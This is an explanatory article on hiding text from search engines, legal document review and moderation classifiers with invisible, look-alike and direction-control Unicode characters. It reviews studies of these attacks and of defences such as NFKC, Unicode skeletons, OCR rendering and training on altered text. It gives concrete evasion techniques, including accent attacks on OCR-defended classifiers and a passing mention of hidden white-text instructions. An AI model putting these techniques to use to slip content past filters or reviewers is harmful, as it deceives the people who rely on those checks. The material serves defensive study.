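The researchers copied articles from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in plain English, and published each one in eight versions, one normal and seven altered in different ways. The alterations were heavy; one version, for instance, had a zero-width space between every pair of neighbouring characters. The Google and Bing tests used 100 random articles, and the researchers spent a year trying to get Google to index all the pages. For Elasticsearch, they could index the whole encyclopedia themselves, more than 224,000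 articles.

They then searched for each article's normal title. An altered page counted as hidden if it was in the index but not on the first page of results. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this happened to altered pages than to normal ones.

| Alteration | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | 98 | 99 |
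| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike characters | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Right-to-left override | 100 | 77 | 99 |
| Backspace | 100 | 58 | 99 |
| Delete | 96 | 69 | 99 |

Google evidently ignored joiners and non-joiners but not the zero-width space, so a system protected against one invisible character may still be fooled by another. Most web browsers showed traces of the backspace and delete versions. Bing had indexed fewer pages, so its figures are less certain.

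Boucher and colleagues also searched for the altered titles, to see whether someone who knew the alteration could find the matching page. In Elasticsearch, this worked as well as a normal search for every alteration except the zero-width space, which almost always failed. On Google, it worked best with look-alikes and right-to-left overrides. An employee could therefore hide a file from the company's lawyers and still find it by searching for the altered word. Lawyers who found one altered document could also copy the altered word into the search box to look for others, but they would only find documents with the same alteration.

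A third test altered the query instead of the page. The researchers put between one and nine alterations at random positions in 100 questions and searched the open web. They measured the disruption as

disruption = 1 − (normal results that still appear / all normal results).

For example, if only three of the ten usual results still appear, the disruption is 0.7. With nine alterations, these were the increases over unaltered queries, again in percentage points.

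| Alteration | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left override | 99 | 98 |
| Look-alike characters | 77 | 88 |
| Zero-width space | 68 | 87 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21 | 61 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 86 |

Three direction-control alterations to a search query cut Google's results to about a tenth of the usual number. A lawyer who copies a name from an altered contract and pastes it into a search could miss results in the same way without knowing it. Retyping the name would avoid this.

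Software that summarises documents is vulnerable too. Boucher and colleagues altered 500 news articles and gave them to three summarising models. The resulting summaries shared little wording with those of the unaltered articles, but some still looked plausible. One summary, of an article about a man who had secretly filmed a colleague, described the right events but left out that police had found more than 90 videos and 1,500 photos. A lawyer who relied on that summary would miss important evidence and have no obvious reason to open the original.

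Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a blog post about the research, warns that a seller of a bogus drug could hide web pages from regulators in this way. The study mentions court disclosures and patents as possible targets but did not test them. A company might similarly disclose an embarrassing fact in a filing that anyone can read but that a keyword search does not find. This would depend on how the filing system and its search software handle unusual characters, which the tests don't show. The tests also date from 2023, and the search companies were warned before publication, so they may have improved their systems since.

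### What the law forbids

US discovery rules leave much of the search to the party that has the documents. In return, its lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the response is complete and correct, as Guha and colleagues explained in 2022. The search need not be exhaustive. But courts have imposed sanctions under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure when lawyers failed to supervise a search or overlooked a database they should have known about, even by honest mistake.

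Deliberate tampering is more serious. Parties generally must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Rule 37 covers destroying or losing electronic evidence with intent to deprive the other side of it. Courts have found intent when a party deleted thousands of emails, installed a program to find and delete particular files, or digitally altered a photograph. Guha and colleagues compare an altered document to the altered photograph. The comparison seems even closer for hidden characters, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a single Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English acronym.

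Lawyers also risk professional discipline. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to unlawfully alter or conceal potential evidence, or to help someone else do so. By 2022 more than 38 states had adopted a duty to keep up with relevant technology, which could apply to a lawyer who mishandled technology-assisted review by mistake. These rules do not bind an employee who alters a memo years before any dispute, and the duty to preserve evidence may not have begun by then.

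Other cases are hard to classify. Using poor OCR software to hide documents would be sanctionable, but using it through carelessness might not be. Guha and colleagues call many such choices gamesmanship, a grey area where a party weakens its search without clearly breaking a rule. A vendor who leaves "JVT" out of the vocabulary could plausibly claim it was ordinary engineering.

### Possible but preventable

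Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is possible but preventable, and less dangerous than other scholars had feared. They expect the threat of sanctions to deter much deliberate tampering. They also argue that most attacks would only partly succeed, because the other side can question witnesses and run further searches, as Broadcom did, and that the parties can agree on safeguards in advance. If any of these protections is missing, they consider abuse highly dangerous and perhaps likely.

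Their argument is convincing for large, crude attacks, because thousands of odd drafts or a badly trained model would leave many traces, but less convincing for a few documents with hidden characters. Deterrence depends on a real chance of getting caught, and Guha and colleagues themselves note that discovery sanctions are rare, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure whether parties comply. Courts also usually presume that a TAR search was adequate until the other side identifies a specific problem. With hidden characters, the best evidence of a problem may be in the documents the search missed.

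There is little evidence of how often any of this happens. Guha and colleagues cite no case in which someone altered characters to hide a document from TAR, and their JVT attacks are hypothetical. They say there is too little data to know how often parties abuse TAR at all, so they consider it too early to propose new sanctions.

Guha and colleagues recommend better agreements between the parties. A widely copied model from a chicken price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, provides for removing duplicates, naming the TAR software and checking random samples of both the selected and the discarded documents. It also requires the producing party to disclose which common words its keyword search ignores, but not the vocabulary of its trained model or how the vendor prepares the text. Guha and colleagues want parties to disclose both, or to let an independent expert inspect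 the system under a duty of confidentiality. Opponents of such rules complain that long negotiations already use up much of the money TAR saves. But a clause requiring the vendor to scan for invisible and look-alike characters, and to report what it finds, would add little to that cost. It would also give the requesting party the specific evidence that courts demand before reopening a search.

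## Cleaning text before a filter reads it

A program that can detect invisible and look-alike characters can also remove or replace them, so that a keyword search or classifier receives the word a person would read. This normalisation takes little computing power and works well on English, but it can seriously damage text in other languages, because writers need some of the characters it changes.

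### What NFKC converts

Unicode can represent some characters in more than one way. For example, é can be one code point or a plain e followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium defines four normal forms so that programs can compare texts that encode the same character differently. NFD splits é into its two parts, and NFC joins them. NFKD and NFKC also replace variants of a character with the ordinary version (the K stands for compatibility).

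One such variant is the full-width f, U+FF46, which is as wide as a Chinese character. *Unicode Character "f" U+FF46 Fullwidth Latin Small Letter F* lists plain f as its equivalent, so NFKC replaces it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) gives other examples: a circled ① becomes 1, the decorative ℌ becomes H, and ¼ becomes 1/4.

NFKC leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged, even though it looks like the Latin a, because Unicode defines it as a separate letter and not as a variant of the Latin one. NFKC also leaves the zero-width space in place because it has no ordinary equivalent.

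### The skeleton algorithm

Unicode Technical Standard 39 deals with characters that look alike, mainly to protect names, such as web addresses and usernames, from imitations like "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters. The current version is 18.0.0, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) describes that version's data files as final.

Among those files is the confusables list, which covers about 6,565 characters according to the developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. It gives each one a prototype, a character or short sequence that stands for everything of the same appearance. The prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and that of œ is o followed by e. To compare two strings, a program first turns each into a "skeleton" in four steps:

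1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Remove all "default ignorable" characters, which normally draw nothing. These include zero-width characters, soft hyphens, variation selectors, tag characters and direction controls.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character without a listed prototype stays as it is.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

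If the two skeletons are identical, the Unicode Consortium calls the strings confusable.

A spammer might write "funding" with a full-width f, a zero-width space after the n and a Cyrillic і. The table shows the word after NFKC and then after the skeleton algorithm, with [ZWSP] marking the zero-width space.

| Stage | Characters | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | ｆ u n [ZWSP] d і n g | None yet |
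| NFKC | f u n [ZWSP] d і n g | U+FF46 becomes U+0066 |
| Skeleton, step 1 | f u n [ZWSP] d і n g | None |
| Skeleton, step 2 | f u n d і n g | U+200B disappears |
| Skeleton, step 3 | f u n d i n g | U+0456 becomes U+0069 |
| Skeleton, step 4 | f u n d i n g | None |

A search for "funding" would still fail after NFKC alone because of the zero-width space and the Cyrillic і. IANA's *cross script homoglyphs 01*, a table of look-alikes from different alphabets, lists that letter as identical to the Latin i. The ordinary word "funding" passes through all the stages unchanged, so its skeleton matches that of the disguised word.

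NFKC is not part of the official algorithm, and NFD does not convert a full-width f. Weber (2013), in *Re*, a mailing-list post about full-width letters missing from the confusables list, quotes an explanation by Mark Davis, one of the standard's editors. Davis wrote that programs should already have converted the text to NFKC or rejected any text not in that form. In practice, few seem to do so. paultendo, in *confusable detection without nfkc*, looked for systems that skip NFKC, expecting a handful, and found that almost all did.

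Running NFKC first can also change the result, because NFKC and the confusables list convert 31 characters differently. For example, NFKC converts the long s (ſ) found in old books to s, the letter it stands for, while the confusables list converts it to f, the letter it looks like. "Congreſs" therefore becomes "Congress" if NFKC runs first and "Congrefs" if only the confusables list is used. A program must process its blocklist and the incoming text in the same way, or such words will not match.

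Programmers can also leave out a step. The skeleton function in codebrowser.dev's *confusable detection.rs*, part of a library for the Rust language, decomposes the text, looks up the prototypes and decomposes the result. It has no separate step to remove ignorable characters, so the zero-width space in "funding" would remain unless the lookup table removed it. A company should test a library on a few altered words before relying on it.

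### Why a classifier should not receive skeletons

The confusables list maps m to rn because the two look alike in small type. A programmer reported this as a mistake (michaelbutler, in *Issue with the json file?*), but it is deliberate. Under this mapping, the skeleton of "money" is "rnoney". The list also maps the digit 1 to a lowercase l.

Replacing "m" with "rn" is harmless when a program compares two skeletons, since "money" on a blocklist also becomes "rnoney". But a classifier trained on ordinary text would see an unfamiliar spelling of every word with an m, much as it would if a spammer had altered the text. The Unicode Consortium warns that programs should definitely not use the mappings to normalise names, and should treat a skeleton like a hash code, an internal value that nobody reads.

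Even comparing skeletons produces some false matches. The skeleton of "bum" is "burn", so a moderation filter that blocks "bum" would also flag "burn". The list also gives characters X and Z the same prototype if both resemble Y, even if nobody would confuse X with Z. The Turkish letters ı and i are equivalent because they look the same under an accent, so *kır* (countryside) and *kir* (dirt) have the same skeleton. The Consortium knows that its test is sometimes too broad. It considered measuring how close two characters look, but this would need much more computing and better data.

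A short table that only restores ordinary letters, like the one Shill and Nandi tested, is better for a classifier. A filter can use both methods, checking skeletons against the blocklist and passing lightly cleaned text to the classifier.

### Resolving direction and deletion controls

Removing invisible characters is not enough when they change the order in which text is displayed. In the earlier payment example, step 2 of the skeleton algorithm would remove the override and leave 4321 instead of the 1234 the reader saw.

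Earlier definitions of the skeleton had this gap, but the current standard adds a stage before the four steps. The program puts the characters in the order the screen would display them, moves accents back after their letters, and replaces brackets and similar signs with their mirror images where the screen would flip them. In the payment example, the program reorders the digits to 1234 before it removes the override, so the text has the same skeleton as an ordinary instruction to pay account 1234.

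Whether two strings look alike can depend on the direction of the surrounding paragraph. The Unicode Consortium gives an example of two strings, each containing a capital A, a digit, an angle bracket and a Hebrew letter, that look alike in a left-to-right paragraph but different in a right-to-left one. A program that compares strings therefore has to specify the direction, and the default is left to right.

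To save time, the standard lets a program skip the reordering in left-to-right text if the string contains no right-to-left characters. This works for most names, which are not allowed to contain direction controls, but a text filter should not rely on it. The payment instruction contains only Latin letters and digits, yet the override still reverses the digits.

Display order is also unsuitable for an Arabic classifier. Listing the displayed letters from left to right reverses each Arabic word, but the classifier was trained on words in their stored order. For Arabic and Hebrew, keeping the stored order and flagging any overrides for review is safer.

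A program needs to handle deletion controls separately because the backspace is not one of the ignorable characters. Suppose the stored text is "fovJ", two backspaces and "ol". A program that removes the backspaces gets "fovJol". It has to apply them instead, so that the first deletes the J and the second deletes the v, leaving "fool". Carriage returns are harder because Windows files normally end every line with a carriage return and a line feed. A program should treat that pair as an ordinary line break, and only a carriage return on its own as suspicious.

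### Words that mix alphabets

Without replacing anything, a program can also look for words that mix scripts (writing systems such as Latin or Cyrillic). In the Unicode Consortium's method, the program looks up which scripts each character belongs to and treats the word as mixed if no script is common to all of them. Digits, punctuation and many symbols count as belonging to every script.

These are the results for some versions of "circle" in the standard:

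| Word | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Latin | Single script |
| Сirсlе | Latin and Cyrillic | Mixed |
| СігсӀе | Cyrillic only | Single script |
| Circ1e | Latin and a digit | Single script |
| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Latin and mathematical letters | Single script |

The test catches a single Cyrillic letter in an English word, including the і in "funding". It misses words made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, and also mathematical letters, which Unicode counts as symbols. Running NFKC first solves the problem of mathematical letters by converting them to plain Latin ones. To catch words made entirely of look-alikes, a program can check whether a word has a double in another script, but the Consortium warns that this flags many legitimate words. The English word "scope" has a Cyrillic double, and many ordinary Russian words have Latin ones. In running text, it would help to compare the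 word with its neighbours, since a lone Cyrillic "ѕсоре" is much stranger in an English sentence than on a Russian page.

A filter should check for mixed scripts word by word, because a message in English and Russian contains two scripts but each word normally contains only one. Some false alarms will remain, such as the Consortium's examples Toys-Я-Us and HλLF-LIFE. The standard makes allowances for languages that routinely combine scripts. It treats the three scripts used in Japanese as one writing system, and version 18 does the same for Chinese characters combined with Latin letters, which version 17 would have counted as mixed.

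### Cleaning before matching

All this work has to happen before the filter looks for keywords. If it searches first, it finds no match for the altered "funding", and a later program may helpfully repair the word on its way to the recipient. The order of the cleaning steps matters as well. For an English message, a sensible sequence is:

1. Decode the text, for example from Base64.
2. Carry out direction and deletion controls.
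3. Apply NFKC.
4. Remove the remaining invisible characters.
5. Replace look-alike letters.
6. Search for keywords and run the classifier.

If the program removed invisible characters before carrying out the direction controls, it would delete the information it needs to restore the order.

### The Facebook study

*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) measured how much cleaning helps a real moderation task. Its four authors, three of whom worked at Facebook, tested their classifier for "engagement bait" (posts that beg for likes, comments or shares) on public posts in English.

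Researchers found ten kinds of text alteration in earlier studies and on Facebook, and wrote two cleaning rules for five of them. The first rule removes fillers. It joins single letters separated by spaces, as in "l i k e", and drops a symbol repeated between the letters of a word, as in "l.i.k.e". The second rule replaces look-alikes, using the confusables list and 38 combinations of characters that resemble a letter, such as /\ for A.

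For the remaining kinds, mostly misspellings and stray punctuation, the team developed word vectors (embeddings) that depend on spelling. Ordinary word vectors can differ completely for "like" and "like" with a typo. The new method, Continuous Word2Vec, compares each word with about 385 reference words:

similarity = length of the shorter word / edit distance

"Like" and "lime" differ by one letter, so their similarity is 4/1 = 4. "Like" and "share" are four edits apart, so their similarity is 4/4 = 1. Identical words get a score of twice the word's length, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. A small neural network then turns the list of similarities into a vector, using the words that usually appear nearby.

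In the test, a program altered every word longer than two letters with a randomly chosen method. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random engagement-bait post higher than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. FastText, in the table, is an older method that builds word vectors from word fragments.

| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts | Altered posts after cleaning |
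|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, 10,000 training posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| FastText, 5,000 training posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.723 |
| FastText, 5,000 original and 5,000 altered | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.750 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |

The two cleaning rules recovered about three-quarters of the loss for the best FastText classifier and a little over a third for BERT. They changed results on the original posts by 0.002 at most, and helped much more than adding altered posts to the training data. A full recovery was unlikely, since the rules address only five of the ten kinds of alteration.

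The new word vectors are less convincing. With both cleaning rules, they scored 0.704 on original posts and 0.673 on altered ones. The paper's summary compares this small drop with FastText's fall from 0.76 to 0.64, but those FastText scores are for uncleaned text. After the same cleaning, the smaller FastText classifier scored higher than the new vectors on both, at 0.763 and 0.723. Bhalerao and colleagues did not test their vectors without cleaning, so we can't tell how much the vectors contributed.

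The filler rule would also miss the trick from the 2026 email campaign, because it requires the same symbol to appear at least twice in a word and the spammers inserted only one. Removing every invisible character from English words would have been simpler and would have caught the trick.

### What cleaning breaks

That simpler rule would damage words in other languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "names" on their own and "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner after the fourth. In Malayalam, a language of southern India, the word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner. The first part of Sri Lanka's name in Sinhala looks wrong without a zero-width joiner.

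The rule would also split up the family emoji and turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into the same plain black flag.

A program can avoid much of this damage by checking the characters around an invisible one. Under the Consortium's rules for names, a non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, or in certain consonant clusters of Indic scripts. English letters meet neither condition, so a filter can remove a non-joiner from "funding" and keep the one in a Persian word. These checks take little computing time because the characters are rare. However, Tamil needs a joining control in only one special case, and the rules also allow one in other places, where it usually makes no visible difference and somebody could still hide one.

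Look-alike tables are biased toward the Latin alphabet. The rule in the Facebook study converts characters to their ASCII equivalents, which makes sense for posts in English. But a table that replaces Cyrillic letters with their Latin look-alikes turns the Russian word *сор* ("litter") into "cop". Only some of the letters in *спасибо* ("thank you") have Latin look-alikes, so the table turns it into a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters, which a mixed-script test treats as suspicious.

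A fairer method would first identify the main language of a message and then replace the stray letters, so that a Latin a in a Russian word becomes Cyrillic. This is difficult when messages are very short or switch languages within a sentence. Bhalerao and colleagues tested only English posts, so their results don't measure any of these problems. They also point out that people in repressive countries may alter text to protect themselves from surveillance, and that the same cleaning would expose them. They urge anyone who uses such methods to investigate the ethics first.

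### Cleaning silently or raising an alarm

A filter's owner can clean a message without penalizing it, or treat the odd characters as evidence against it. Cleaning without a penalty is kinder to innocent people. Someone who copies a paragraph from a website may unknowingly paste in a few soft hyphens, and the classifier should score only the words.

But silent cleaning discards useful information. Microsoft discovered the 2026 email campaign because its engineers were flagging tag characters. If a program had silently removed those characters first, the messages would have looked like any other loan offers.

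The Unicode Consortium also favours warnings over automatic punishment. It describes unusual characters as one of perhaps many factors in deciding whether to warn a user about a suspicious name. Someone who tries to register such a name might get a "soft no", a refusal they can appeal with more information. For incoming email, the Consortium suggests a wavy underline beneath an address that breaks its rules. Those rules forbid, among other things, overrides in the sender's displayed name and more than four accents in a row.

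The two approaches work well together. The program gives the cleaned text to the classifier and separately reports what it changed and where. A moderation system can then give little weight to a soft hyphen, none to a joiner in an emoji, and a lot to a tag character inside an English word. This also answers most of the objection that Wang and colleagues raised after their tests in Chinese. Their objection concerned visible choices by the writer, such as dialect spelling, whereas a hidden character that splits a word is much harder to explain innocently.

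No warning will appear if the stored characters are perfectly normal, as in the Noroboto contract with its deceptive font.

### Keeping the original in legal records

A lawyer should search a cleaned copy of a document but keep the original, because the hidden characters may be evidence of tampering, which a party may have a duty to preserve.

Cleaning can also change what a document means. NFKC turns ¼ into 1/4, so a fee of 1¼% becomes 11/4%. It also turns superscripts into ordinary characters, so 10⁹ becomes 109. The Unicode Consortium warns that such replacements can cause problems in mathematics, where a character's form affects its meaning. An error like this is a nuisance in a search index but could be expensive in the only surviving copy of a contract.

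The practical solution is to store the original file unchanged, build a cleaned copy for searching, and keep a record that matches positions in the two. The record is needed because cleaning changes the length of the text. When a lawyer searches for "JVT", the software cleans the query in the same way, finds the match in the cleaned copy and opens the original at the right place. It can also show which characters it changed, so the lawyer can judge whether they came from a bad scan, a foreign keyboard or a deliberate attempt to hide the text.

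Another reason to keep the original text is that the Unicode Consortium does not promise that a string will have the same skeleton in the next version of the standard. An archive that stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update, and it can only do that properly from the original text.

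## Reading the rendered page and training sturdier models

Cleaning depends on a list of characters to remove or replace, and no list is complete. A program can instead render the text as an image, read the text back from the image and classify the result, which is closer to what a person does. Developers can also train or redesign the classifier so that a few odd characters affect its decisions less.

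### The OCR defence

Boucher and colleagues proposed reading the picture in *Bad Characters*, as a single defence against all four of their tricks. It has four steps:

1. Carry out the direction and deletion controls.
2. Draw the resulting text as a picture in a chosen font.
3. Read the picture by OCR.
4. Give the OCR text to the original model.

If "funding" has a tag space in the middle, the picture shows only the seven letters, so OCR should return the ordinary word. An OCR program trained on English will normally read the Cyrillic а in "cаsh" as a Latin a. The filter's owner does not have to retrain the model or know which trick the sender used.

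The researchers tested the defence on English-to-French translation, not moderation. For each kind of alteration, they took the 500 sentences they had already altered to mislead the translation model, drew them in Unifont, and read them with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program they had adapted to that font. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. Tesseract misread look-alikes more often than ordinary letters, so the defence weakened as the number of look-alikes grew.

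Tesseract also misread some unaltered sentences, which lowered the normal quality of the translations by 6.2%. The researchers again measured quality by BLEU, whose formula is:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. B lowers the score when the translation is shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

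Take the sentence about the father from the earlier translation example. The reference is "Et je pense à mon père." With one hidden character in "about", the model produced "Et je pense que c'est un bout de course pour mon père." Counting the full stop as a word, this has 13 words, and six of them occur in the reference. Four of the 12 pairs match, as do two of the 11 runs of three, but none of the ten runs of four. A zero would wipe out the whole score, so scoring programs commonly substitute a small value, here 1/20. The result is

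(6/13 × 4/12 × 2/11 × 1/20)^(1/4) ≈ 0.193,

or 19.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, which is the score in the paper. The cost of the defence is small by comparison. A system that normally scores 40 would fall to about 37.5. Moderation might suffer more or less than this, because a misread word in a comment matters only if the verdict depends on it.

### Newer readers and the work of drawing text

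Boucher and colleagues expected better OCR to reduce the loss, and it probably has, since the 6.2% figure comes from one program in 2021. General language models can now read text in pictures too. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) used one, Qwen3.6-35B, to read words that the paper's own model had drawn. A language model may output the most likely word instead of the one in the picture, so Hu and colleagues showed it only the drawn answer and the last few words before it, without the question. Using such a model also takes far more computing than using a table of look-alikes.

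Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, point out that these models take pictures of a fixed size, so software has to cut a long message into pieces. A cut through a letter can make it unreadable, and a cut through a word separates letters from the neighbours that help a model recognise them. The software then has to join the pieces without adding false spaces. The font and its size also affect the result, so a company that changes either should test the defence again.

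### Accents that break OCR

The same study found a serious weakness in the OCR defence. An attacker cannot directly change the pixels of a picture the defender draws, but can alter the picture slightly by adding combining marks to the text. Unicode has 256 of these code points, each of which adds an accent or similar sign to the letter before it.

Boucher and colleagues again used differential evolution to choose the accents and their positions. This time they ran the search against the defended system, which used TrOCR, a newer OCR model from Microsoft, to read the rendered text. IBM's toxicity classifier with the OCR defence was right 87.6% of the time without added accents. Two accents pushed its accuracy below 50%, and five reduced it to 31.8%. OCR-defended translation also got much worse. Its score on chrF, which compares short runs of characters instead of words, fell from 60.9 to 24.2.

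In a separate test on short English sentences, adding five accents made TrOCR's output differ from the original text by an average of about 12 character edits. An accent can therefore cause TrOCR to misread more than the letter it is attached to.

People had little trouble reading the accented sentences. The researchers asked 194 people to retype some of them without the marks and to judge whether other accented sentences were toxic. For each of the six sentences that the defended classifier got wrong, between 93.8% and 99.0% of the readers gave the right answer. The marks are visible, so this attack isn't imperceptible as *Bad Characters* defines the term. A moderator would notice the marks but still recognise the insult.

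The researchers recommend deleting the combining marks from U+0300 to U+036F before drawing the text, and claim that this fully stops the attack. It stops the version they tested, but that range contains only 112 of the 256 marks. Deleting it also misses the accent in letters such as é when they are stored as one code point. A defender should apply NFD first and then remove the marks from every range.

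This would damage text in languages such as Vietnamese, where accents distinguish words. For such cases, Boucher and colleagues suggest training the model on accented text, but warn that the model may then learn to recognise characters that people can no longer read.

### Attacks on the pixels

A sender who supplies the picture, such as a scan or screenshot, can alter it directly. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) describes attacks on Tesseract that changed a tiny fraction of the pixels, all near the few words the attacker wanted it to misread. However, changes large enough to work on a physical page generally made the picture so noisy that Tesseract rejected it. Printing and rescanning a suspicious file might therefore remove the subtler changes.

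*Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch* (2023) puts a pattern behind text to stop OCR from reading it, which is meant to protect writers from people who copy their work by taking screenshots. One pattern works behind any characters and was effective against several commercial OCR services. A spammer could put the same pattern behind an advertisement. Both studies predate the current image-reading models, which may respond differently.

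### Comparing the two readings

The OCR defence discards the stored text, but for an important document it is better to keep that text and compare it with the OCR output. A program extracts the stored text, draws each page as an image and reads it by OCR, then lines up the two results word by word. It ignores harmless differences, such as hyphens at line ends, and shows the rest to a person next to the page image.

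| Text that software extracts | Text on the page | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Maryland | Deceptive font |
| $400. | $1,400,000. | False ToUnicode table |
| 4321, after an override | 1234 | Direction control |
| cаsh, with a Cyrillic а | cash | Look-alike character |
| A hidden instruction | Nothing | White text on a white page |

The program should not clean the stored text before the comparison, because cleaning could remove the difference it is looking for. The OCR program should receive only the picture. If a language model does the OCR and is also given the stored text, it may repeat "Delaware" from that text instead of reading "Maryland" in the picture.

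Comparing the OCR text with the stored text also makes the accent attack less useful. If the accents garble the OCR text, the two no longer match, so the program flags the page. To avoid this, the attacker would have to make OCR read exactly the false words in the file while a person reads the true ones, which is much harder than causing an arbitrary mistake. Comparison also catches the false settlement amount in the table, which checking the font alone would miss.

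Rendering text and reading it with OCR works much better for contracts than for social media. Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day and needs a tenth of a second of processor time to render and read each one. It would need about 1,160 processors running all day. If OCR misreads one post in a thousand, moderators would also get a million false alarms a day. A 40-page contract might take under a minute and produce a dozen false alarms, which a lawyer could check quickly.

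A platform also has less to gain from the comparison. An ordinary post contains no font of its own, so cleaning the characters already deals with most of what the comparison would find. The platform could run the comparison only on posts in which a quick check finds unusual characters.

### Training on altered text

Moderation researchers were training classifiers on disguised insults before *Bad Characters*. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) assumed that the attacker could not see a filter's scores but could use public collections of comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They trained a simple classifier on 1.78 million such comments, about 6% of them toxic, and selected the 50,000 words it most strongly associated with toxicity.

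Their program then altered those words in other comments. It shuffled the letters inside a word, replaced some letters with look-alikes, or swapped the word for a similar spelling. It also repeated the comment's harmless phrases at the end to dilute the abuse. Ten people rated a sample of 200 comments, some altered and some not, and the alterations made no statistically significant difference to how toxic the comments seemed.

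As a defence, the researchers altered the training comments in the same way. They also built a "denoising" model, which learned to recover the original words from the letters of the altered words and the words around them. The surrounding words help because "duck" can be a bird or a disguised swear word. The table shows the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Unaltered comments | Altered comments | Altered comments, after training on alterations |
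|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based model | 82% | 34% | 63% |
| fastText | 90% | 49% | 64% |
| BERT | 91% | 60% | 77% |
| Denoising model | 89% | 60% | 73% |
| BERT and denoising model together | Not reported | 73% | 80% |

Training on altered comments recovered about half of what BERT had lost. Combining BERT with the denoising model worked best because the denoising model coped better with altered spelling and BERT with the added phrases. After training, BERT did slightly worse on unaltered comments. It still caught 90% of the toxic ones, but its F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.653, which means it flagged more harmless comments. Training helped BERT much less on a smaller set of tweets. Alterations had cut the share of offensive tweets it caught from 72% to 34%, and training raised that share only to 45%.

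These figures are for known alterations, because the same program altered the training and test comments using the same word list. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can easily change the list. They also cite earlier translation research in which training on artificial errors helped with similar errors but not with those people naturally make. The denoising model doesn't need the attacker's word list, but its developers still have to anticipate the kinds of alteration. The study didn't test invisible characters.

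Training can still help with misspellings and other visible tricks that are hard to undo with rules. For invisible characters and common look-alikes, cleaning the text takes less work and is more predictable.

### Models that take bytes or code points

Another option is a model that reads bytes instead of word fragments. When ByT5, the byte-based model from the legibility tests, reads "cаsh" with a Cyrillic а, it receives the usual bytes for c, s and h, and two unfamiliar bytes in place of the usual one for a. A model with larger tokens may not recognize the word at all. Seth and colleagues hoped that reading bytes would make ByT5 more robust to replaced characters, but they tested how well it judged legibility, not how well it moderated disguised messages.

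Results for CANINE, a Google model that takes code points as input, show that a model without a conventional tokeniser can still fail badly on altered text. In *When Vision Fails*, a version trained to answer questions about a passage had an F1 of 67.6 out of 100 on unaltered text and 5.0 after the search added five accents. The model had no special training on accents, and the attacker could choose the most damaging ones, which made the test especially harsh. The study did not retrain CANINE or test it on look-alikes.

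### Models that take pictures of text

Some models learn language directly from pictures of text, so they need no separate OCR step. One of the first was PIXEL, which *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) compares with BERT. PIXEL handled most kinds of altered spelling better than BERT did, especially look-alikes when the task was to label parts of speech. But it was less accurate on ordinary English, averaging 74.1 against BERT's 80.0 on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

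*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives each word as a separate small picture but produces ordinary text. The researchers compared it with a conventional model of similar size, trained on the same English books and Wikipedia articles. The table shows each model's perplexity (lower is better) as they replaced more characters at random.

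| Share of characters replaced | Picture-based model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 139 | 269 |
| 10% | 185 | 18,581 |
| 30% | 311 | 63,840 |
| 50% | 485 | 79,457 |

The difference was smaller on a practical task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 0.3 for the picture-based model and 0.6 for the conventional one as the noise increased. Guessing would be right about half the time, so even a drop of 0.3 leaves little useful accuracy.

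Hu and colleagues trained a larger picture-based model on eight languages. It averaged 73.8 on GLUE, compared with 75.6 for GPT-2, an older conventional model. When the researchers replaced 10% of the letters in two English tests with look-alikes, their models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, while two conventional models kept 26% to 56%.

With 20% replaced, the paper's largest model answered 11.4% of a set of simple reasoning questions correctly, compared with 8.0% and 4.2% for the conventional models. But it scored 34.6% on the unaltered questions in the main results, so the replacements seem to have cut its accuracy by about two-thirds, even though the picture looked almost the same to a human.

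The look-alikes in this test all came from fonts that the researchers supplied with the model. Its performance dropped sharply when the look-alikes came from other fonts or the whole text was in a different font. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because the model had trained almost entirely on one font. A moderation system can always draw messages in the font its model was trained on, though it may need another font for rare characters. Scans and PDFs are a bigger problem because their authors choose the font.

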